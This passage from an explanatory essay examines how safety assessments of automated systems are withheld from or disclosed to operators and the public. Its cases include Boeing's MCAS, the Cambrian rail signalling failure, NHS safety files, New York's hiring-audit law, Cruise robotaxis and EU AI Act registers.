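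Boeing described the risk differently in its internal documents. Six versions of its MCAS requirements document from 2015 to 2018, including one dated 30 March 2016, mention a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot reacted too slowly. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic if pilots were that slow, but one class lower, as hazardous, if they were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. Pilots already practised for a runaway stabiliser, which calls for the same procedure, but a false MCAS activation came with several other warnings and did not look like the failure they had trained for.

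The committee found no evidence that anyone gave the simulator result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of it while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020. After the 2012 simulator session, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether pilots who had been trained on the system or knew about it would respond quickly enough, but most airline pilots had no such training or knowledge.

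Boeing also knew that a cockpit alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. The "AOA Disagree" alert tells pilots that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing recorded the fault in August 2017 and decided a month later to leave the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it issued a manual for Lion Air's aircraft that described and pictured a working alert.

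Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after a miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS. The same aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight but landed safely. A working alert on that flight could have led mechanics to the sensor, although two earlier checks of the sensor had missed the fault. Boeing did not publicly acknowledge that the alert did not work until after the crash.

### After the first crash

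On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its directive listed nine signs of trouble, including the AOA Disagree alert "if the option is installed", but did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that mentioning a system that was not in their manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency, and that they needed to apply the procedure rather than diagnose the software.

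Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. She told the committee that without a description of MCAS, pilots lacked an adequate mental model of what the aircraft was doing, and that the long list of signs did not help them tell this failure from others. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines, many of which had asked for the information. Most MAX pilots first learned of the system from that message or from the news reports that followed.

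On 27 November Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One Boeing official denied that a single failure could bring the aircraft down, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known the function was on their aircraft. Counting the pilot as part of the system is common and can be sound, but it makes the pilot's knowledge a safety component, much like a second sensor.

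### The forecast of fifteen crashes

On 3 December 2018, the FAA predicted that the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, during the fleet's life if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which it expected by July 2019. A rough calculation helps to explain why. If one crew in 100 fails and 15 aircraft crash, there must be about 1,500 false activations in the fleet's life. Spread over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, that is one activation for every 96 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to some 233 such years, so

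expected false activations before the repair ≈ 233 ÷ 96 ≈ 2.4

expected crashes before the repair ≈ 2.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.024

or about a one in 40 chance of a crash. Nearly all the comfort in that figure comes from the assumption about crews. By December, investigators knew of two airline crews who had faced a false activation, both on the same Lion Air aircraft, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before the repair would be 1.2. Two flights are far too few to measure a failure rate, and the directive had since warned pilots, but they gave no support to a figure of 99 in 100.

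Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months later. Its pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motors, as the procedure required. Air pressure on the tail then made the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand very hard to turn, and they switched the motors back on.

Hardly anyone outside the FAA and Boeing had seen the FAA's forecast. A review board at the FAA's Seattle office discussed it on 11 December. Boeing told FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that its own analysis and the repair timetable were consistent with the FAA's conclusions. In the hearing record published as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that the FAA's analysis was never shared outside the agency and Boeing. Even Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA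 would not tell the committee which other senior officials knew of it.

Airlines and pilots could not read the forecast until the committee released it in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. An airline that had seen it earlier could have tested its crews in a simulator and told the FAA how many coped.

Congress later ordered a review of the method by the National Academy of Sciences. The reviewers found that the only national guidance on it was one published handbook, and that the FAA had no formal training course in it and "only one recognized subject-matter expert", according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. They thought this limited expertise had probably contributed to gaps in the FAA's risk assessments, and they made 13 recommendations. With so few people able to question an analysis, an assumption like 99 in 100 could easily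 go unchallenged.

### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

Boeing did not pass on some of what it knew, whereas the supplier of a train control system in Wales did not realise it had anything to tell. Since 2011, trains on the Cambrian lines have run without lineside signals. A computer sends each train its permitted speed, which is displayed on a screen in the cab. Late on 19 October 2017 the computer stopped sending temporary speed limits. The next morning four trains ran without them, and one travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit near a level crossing. Nobody was hurt.

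*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the failure to an automatic restart of the signalling computer shortly after 11 p.m. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits in the computer's memory, and a second system had to reload them. That system met only the second of four safety levels, but the specification called for the fourth and strictest, which allows a dangerous failure about once in a billion hours. To make up the difference, the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on signallers to compare the limits on a screen with a printed list after each restart, before they let trains move.

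Each safety level is roughly ten times stricter than the one below, so the signallers had to catch about 99 in every 100 bad uploads. But the same software both loaded the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, probably because of corrupted data, the screen went on showing the old limits as if they were in force, so the signallers' comparison was bound to find a match.

The signallers' check would have worked only if the screen had drawn its information by a separate route, and nobody had written that down. Engineers in France drew up the requirements and engineers in Spain wrote the software, probably without knowing that the check depended on this separation. The failure produced an error message on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the supplier's manual nor the signallers' training mentioned such messages.

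Network Rail, which owns the line and employs the signallers, had reviewed the supplier's documents without noticing the gap. RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine them closely enough. Network Rail had engaged an independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, which asked for proof that someone had fully assessed the product. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, replied that there was no safety case for the product itself, because the French railway for which it was developing a similar version had not required one. The assessor accepted a French review instead. The French project later moved its speed limits into permanent memory, a change that would have prevented the Welsh failure, but neither Network Rail nor the assessor knew about it.

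RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for the product would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which took over the supplier, told investigators that nobody could have written one, because the product ran on commercial hardware and software. The engineers who had missed the problem in their hazard analysis would also have written the safety case, so RAIB's conclusion depends largely on that safety case being rigorous.

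Missing records then hampered the inquiry. So few of the original design records survived that Hitachi STS had to reconstruct how its own software worked. Technicians had also deleted the database and allowed the logs to be overwritten while restoring the service, because neither company had told them what to save. RAIB could therefore identify corrupted data only as the probable cause.

Staff at the control centre now check the limits independently after every restart. RAIB recommended that Network Rail tell suppliers which safety documents it expects and make sure evidence can be traced, and Network Rail has since reported completing that work. Stewart (2024), in the letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, told RAIB that the rail regulator had closed the recommendation for a technical repair, more than six years after the incident.

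### Two safety files for each hospital system

English health law is meant to prevent this kind of gap by requiring safety cases from both the makers and the operators of digital health systems. Under a standard called DCB0129, the maker must produce a safety case for the product. Under its companion, DCB0160, each hospital or other health body that uses the system must produce another for its own circumstances. The maker can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because a prescribing program that is safe on a well-staffed ward may not be safe in a crowded emergency department.

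For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to 239 National Health Service bodies, asking how many of their systems had these files. They received replies from 204, though not all could answer every question.

| Files the health body could show | Share of systems in use |
|---|---|
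| Both | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Health body's own only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because different numbers of bodies answered each question. Systems without a file may still have been assessed, and some files may be poor. Some respondents counted only a few core systems while others reported hundreds, so the true gap may be larger.

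Health bodies had written their own safety case for about two-thirds of the systems for which they held the maker's safety case, but for only about 6 per cent of the others. Careful organisations probably obtain the maker's and write their own, which would explain some of the difference. Working out what a system could do on a ward is also much harder without the maker's account of how it can fail.

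One respondent wrote that its buyers did not request the maker's file because suppliers should provide it by default, and that nobody recorded whether the suppliers did. No central body monitors compliance. The clinicians who sign the files typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. Still, 13 of the bodies reported both files for every system, including one with 50 systems, so the standards can be met.

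A fault in an automated system can go unnoticed for years. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a program used by family doctors that miscalculated patients' risk of heart disease from 2009 to 2016, affecting more than 260,000 people. They argue that a long record without reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because staff often work around software problems without reporting them.

### Duties to inform the operator

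The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The EU's medical device rules require makers to tell users about residual risks and any training they need. Neither law gives users a general right to see the risk assessment behind the instructions.

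On paper, railway engineering has stricter rules. A product's safety case should state the conditions under which the product meets its safety target, and whoever builds the product into a larger system must show how they satisfy each condition.

| Duty | What the operator receives | What the operator must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Instructions for use | Follow them, assign competent staff, monitor the system | The instructions omit the reasons behind them |
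| Railway safety cases | Conditions on which the safety claim depends | Show that each condition holds | The supplier overlooks a condition |
| English health standards | Maker's safety case | Write its own safety case | Nobody checks that either file exists |

The Cambrian signallers followed their instruction to compare the screen with the printed list, and that instruction could appear in compliant instructions for use. But the check depended on the screen getting its data by a separate route. If someone had known this, an engineer at Network Rail could have asked to see the route. Pilots might have been told, "The safety assessment assumes that you will counter this movement within four seconds," and any airline could have tested that in a simulator. An international panel that reviewed the MAX found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react.

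### Reasons for not telling operators

Training costs best explain why MCAS was left out of the manuals. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would feel like the older aircraft and save its customers that expense. Describing a new system in the manual might have led a regulator to ask for more training. This explanation is an inference from Boeing's incentives, since Forkner gave the FAA a different reason.

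He argued, in effect, that pilots would be overloaded. They cannot study every line of software, and a manual that described everything in equal detail would bury what matters. The American Airlines pilots accepted this, but argued that they should know about a system that could take control of the aircraft from them. Avoiding overload is a good reason to keep a description short, but it does not excuse the manual for describing an alert as working when it was not, because an accurate description would have been no longer.

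Fear of liability may have influenced what Boeing told airlines after the Lion Air crash. Its November 2018 message explained MCAS without mentioning the accident, perhaps because Boeing expected lawsuits or because an investigation was under way. Withholding information also carries legal risks. Southwest's pilots' union sued Boeing over the omission, and Oskrochi and colleagues expect that injured patients could use a missing safety file as evidence that a hospital had been reckless.

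Operators rarely need source code, which companies can reasonably withhold as a trade secret. Boeing could have explained when MCAS moves the tail, how far, and how to stop it, without revealing anything a competitor could use. Official secrecy better describes the restrictions on some of the FAA's papers. When DeFazio published documents about the MAX, he had to deal with export-restriction markings, and remarked that the FAA apparently stamped everything that way.

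None of these reasons explains the Cambrian line or most of the missing hospital files. Ansaldo STS did not know about the flaw, and some hospitals had never asked for the maker's file. A law against concealment would have changed little in either case. Buyers would have had to keep the system out of service until they had the document and someone competent had read it.

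## What the public and the people affected are told

Operators usually get at least a manual. The people a system acts on often get nothing unless a law requires it, and the laws differ in what they require. People may learn that a system is in use, that someone has assessed it, or what the assessment contains. A pedestrian at the hospital gate can see that the shuttle drives itself, and might learn from the city's website that the developer wrote a safety case and an outside assessor reviewed it. The pedestrian would learn only from the safety case or an honest summary that a stranded shuttle stays where it is until a supervisor moves it, and that the supervisor may have three others to move first.

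When a program makes decisions in an office, even its use can be hard to discover, because nobody sees it drive past.

### Australian agencies that automate decisions

Sixty-four Australian statutes allow officials to have a computer program make decisions. In January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Its staff searched the websites of 23 agencies allowed to automate decisions in this way, to see whether a member of the public could tell from fairly simple searches that an agency was doing so.

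- Four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions.
- Nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they did so.
- Ten did not mention it.

None of the agencies had published guidelines or policies on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed that they used them did not clearly explain how the programs worked in practice. The four included Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under an earlier name, and the health department, which uses an algorithm to set older people's funding for care at home. The health department's page named the official who authorises automation and gave a few brief examples.

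These figures do not show that 19 agencies broke the law. An agency may have the power to automate decisions and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask agencies whether they used it. It found outside evidence, such as media reports, that two of the agencies that did not disclose automated decisions were probably making them, though its agency-by-agency results list three. The review measures only what the public can find out, not whether agencies are hiding something.

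One agency's website said it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, while a program calculated the agency's fees. The statement could still be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. But a disclosure rule limited to AI would also have missed Robodebt, which relied on an averaging formula that was not AI. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) therefore wants agencies to list every kind of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators.

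Australian law also bars an agency from letting a person suffer because of a rule it failed to publish, if the person could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing the rule. For example, someone who knew that an agency averaged annual income might have kept old payslips. The Robodebt commission recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, when organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). The duty does not cover any assessment of those programs. The Department of Education, commenting on the OAIC's plans for fuller publication, asked that the extra administrative burden be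 appropriate and well targeted. That is a fair request, though a department needs, for its own purposes, a list of the programs that make decisions about people.

### Registers in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

Other governments collect such information in one place. The counts below come from different years and methods, so they can't rank the three countries.

| Country and date | Public entries | What an entry contains | What the count can't show |
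|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2024 | 18 impact assessments | The department's answers and the risk score | How many systems needed an assessment |
| Britain, January 2025 | 33 records | Purpose, data, human role, main risks | How many tools are missing |
| Netherlands, October 2024 | About 5 per cent of 433 AI systems | Purpose and, where supplied, the assessments carried out | Whether the agencies reported all their systems |

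The Canadian figure looks worst beside the 303 automated tools that Joanna Redden's team at Western University listed in the federal government that spring. Many of those tools needed no assessment, because they answered simple questions, supported research or never got beyond a trial. In November 2025 the government added a register of more than 400 AI systems. It gives the public far more information about the government's use of AI, but its entries are not impact assessments.

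The British government announced in February 2024 that central departments must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee criticised how few had been published. Nobody outside the departments had a full list of tools to compare with the published records.

The Dutch figures are the most informative because the Netherlands Court of Audit questioned 70 central government organisations directly. About 22 of their 433 AI systems were in the public register, where listing was not yet compulsory. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using, so even under a stricter publication rule they would have had no assessments of those systems to publish. However, the figures are self-reported, and the 433 systems included experiments.

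### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on software to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit of it every year, post a summary on their website, and tell applicants that they use it. The law sets no minimum score, on the theory that applicants will avoid biased employers.

To see what an applicant could find, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

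A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the employer decides whether the law covers its software. The law can cover a product at a firm where its score outweighs every other factor, but not at a firm where managers give the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the firms that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

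Employers also have a reason not to publish a poor audit result, because breaking the audit law may be less risky than revealing evidence of discrimination. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine under the audit law is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. In December 2025 New York State wrote liability for discriminatory effects into its human rights law, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns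 that using a tool with known disparities is now riskier.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, posted by 31 organisations, some of which sell the audited software. They could find audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. At least one auditor had tested a tool with scores from a random number generator. More than half the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit reports many ratios.

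The audits' main weakness is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 500 applicants did not give their sex. If all 500 were women and the software rejected them all, then

women's selection rate = 270 ÷ (1,000 + 500) = 18 per cent

and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to about 1.7. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28 per cent, which is still too high for an applicant to take a reported 0.9 at face value.

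The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, audited the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years and called it ineffective. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that applicants had no grounds for complaint.

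The department accepted most of the recommendations. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists and warned firms about harmful uses of algorithms. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm's review of his first ten months, describes a 131.5 million dollar settlement with the delivery company DoorDash but no case under the hiring law. In 2026 the Comptroller criticised the city itself for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to the political magazine City & State (2026). The city replied that its March report listed a record number of tools.

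### What Cruise knew about children

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in full view of the public in San Francisco, but its safety staff's written concerns about children became public only through a leak. In November 2023 The Intercept, an American news site, reported on internal documents in which staff warned that the cars might not take extra care around children. A careful driver slows down near a child, who may suddenly run into the road, whereas software that treats a child as a small adult will predict steadier movement. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* described a test drive in which a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 miles per hour. The Intercept specified that the side mirror had struck the dummy. The company knew of the problem and kept the cars in service while it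 worked on it.

Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and denied that its cars failed to detect them or take appropriate care. It had estimated from simulations that a collision with a child might happen once in 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on that figure. None of its cars had hit a child on the road.

The clean record was too short to confirm the estimate. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the formula used for Waymo's record, that mileage without a collision rules out only rates above one in 1.7 million miles, about 180 times the rate Cruise estimated. The estimate therefore depended on the simulation, including how often simulated children ran into the road. The Intercept reported that, according to the documents, the cars had met few small children from which to estimate the risk. The estimate may have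 been sound, but nobody outside the company could check it.

A regulator who read the assessment could have kept the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, or asked for tests with dummies that run, while a parent could have done little more than watch a child more closely. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company would still keep such a document private unless NHTSA asked for it.

Cruise also gave some regulators an incomplete account of the 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. At first it told them only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to Fortune (2024). Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reported that Californian regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful. General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

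### What the EU will publish

The EU's AI Act will create a public database of the stand-alone high-risk systems it lists, such as software for hiring or for deciding who gets benefits. Providers must enter each system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its declaration of conformity and, for most systems, the instructions for use. They do not have to publish the risk assessment or the test results.

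Public authorities must also register the systems they use, with summaries of their fundamental rights assessment and any data protection assessment they made. A welfare claimant could therefore read a summary of the risks the benefits office identified, but someone refused a loan by a bank could not, because private companies send their assessments to the supervisory authority and not to the database.

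The exemptions cover some of the most serious decisions. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as software that controls a power grid, go into national registers. AI that is a safety component in a product, such as a lift, falls outside the database.

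The 2026 amendments delayed these duties until December 2027, along with the other rules for stand-alone systems. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk after all, for instance because it does only a minor preparatory task, must still register that decision. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it. Without it, the EU would have had the same problem as New York, because outsiders could not have told an exempt system from one whose provider had ignored the law.

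### Reasons for keeping assessments private

Developers most often object that publication would reveal trade secrets. A rival could learn a good deal from source code, training data or a full hazard analysis, but not much from a program's purpose and its error rate among honest claimants. Courts have distinguished between a company's right to keep a secret and a public body's right to rely on it. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's formula, which the teachers could not check. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go ahead, reasoning that if secrecy made fair treatment impossible, the remedy was to drop the policy and let the company keep its secret.

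Agencies that look for fraud reasonably keep exact thresholds secret, because cheats could adapt to them. If a program flags anyone whose declared rent exceeds 60 per cent of declared income, a fraudster who knows the rule can declare 59. The agencies have much less reason to withhold facts that a cheat can't use, such as which records they compare, how many people they flag and how many of those turn out to be honest. The Dutch government kept the whole risk model of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, secret because it feared that cheats would adapt. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside could verify how the model worked.

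Security is a stronger reason for withholding details, especially for physical systems. A safety case for the shuttle might disclose that steam blinds the camera and the laser scanner at the same time, which a vandal could exploit. Such passages are usually blacked out. Readers then can't tell whether the missing text describes a danger or something embarrassing, so redaction works best if an independent body sees the full text and confirms that the published version is fair.

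The hardest objection to answer is that people write less candidly for the public. An engineer who expects a journalist or a claimant's lawyer to read the hazard analysis may leave out doubts, which are its most useful part. The blunt passages in Cruise's documents, like the account of the test pilot's slow reaction in Boeing's, came from people writing for colleagues. In New York, some employers apparently withheld audits that could be used against them, which supports the objection. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the city had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

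Sending the full assessment to an independent body and publishing a summary reduces this problem. The author still has to worry about how that body will read the assessment, but the body can ask questions before drawing conclusions. Wright and colleagues also note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that voluntarily publish an audit. Such protection would encourage honesty but somewhat disadvantage applicants whom the tool had treated unfairly. Gerchick and colleagues would make concealment harder by requiring employers to file every audit with the city, which would keep them all on one public page.

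Notifying the person affected by a decision avoids most of these objections, because the notice need not reveal how the system works. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From July 2027, a Californian employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone must tell that person and name someone to contact, as National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* explains. The EU's AI Act will give people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

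A notice arrives while the person can still respond, but it helps only if there is something they can do. New York employers must tell applicants how to request another selection process, but do not have to offer one unless another law requires it. Applicants also cannot tell from their own notices whether a tool rejects one group more often than another, because each sees only one result.

### Whether publication changes designs or decisions

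The best evidence that publishing test results can lead companies to improve their products comes from outsiders who tested products and named the makers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested them the next year, after all three companies had released new versions, and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group.

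The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2018 and they may have been improving too. But the speed and size of the changes make it likely that publicity played a part. The results were also easy to use, since they gave one number per company for the same test. Customers could choose another supplier, unlike welfare claimants, who can't choose another office.

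New York's audits have produced much less. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Before the study began, another had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, and it did not answer when the researchers asked why. Nobody can say whether applicants to either firm were better off, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of the people who read applications. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

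Disclosure has changed decisions about benefits when people could use what was disclosed in court. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut many of those budgets, it refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a federal judge ordered the state to hand it over. Experts working for the recipients found serious flaws in the data behind it, and in 2016 the judge ruled that the budgets were too unreliable to satisfy the constitution. The recipients had known for years that their budgets had fallen, but they needed the formula, a lawyer and people who could check the statistics to show that the state had got them wrong.
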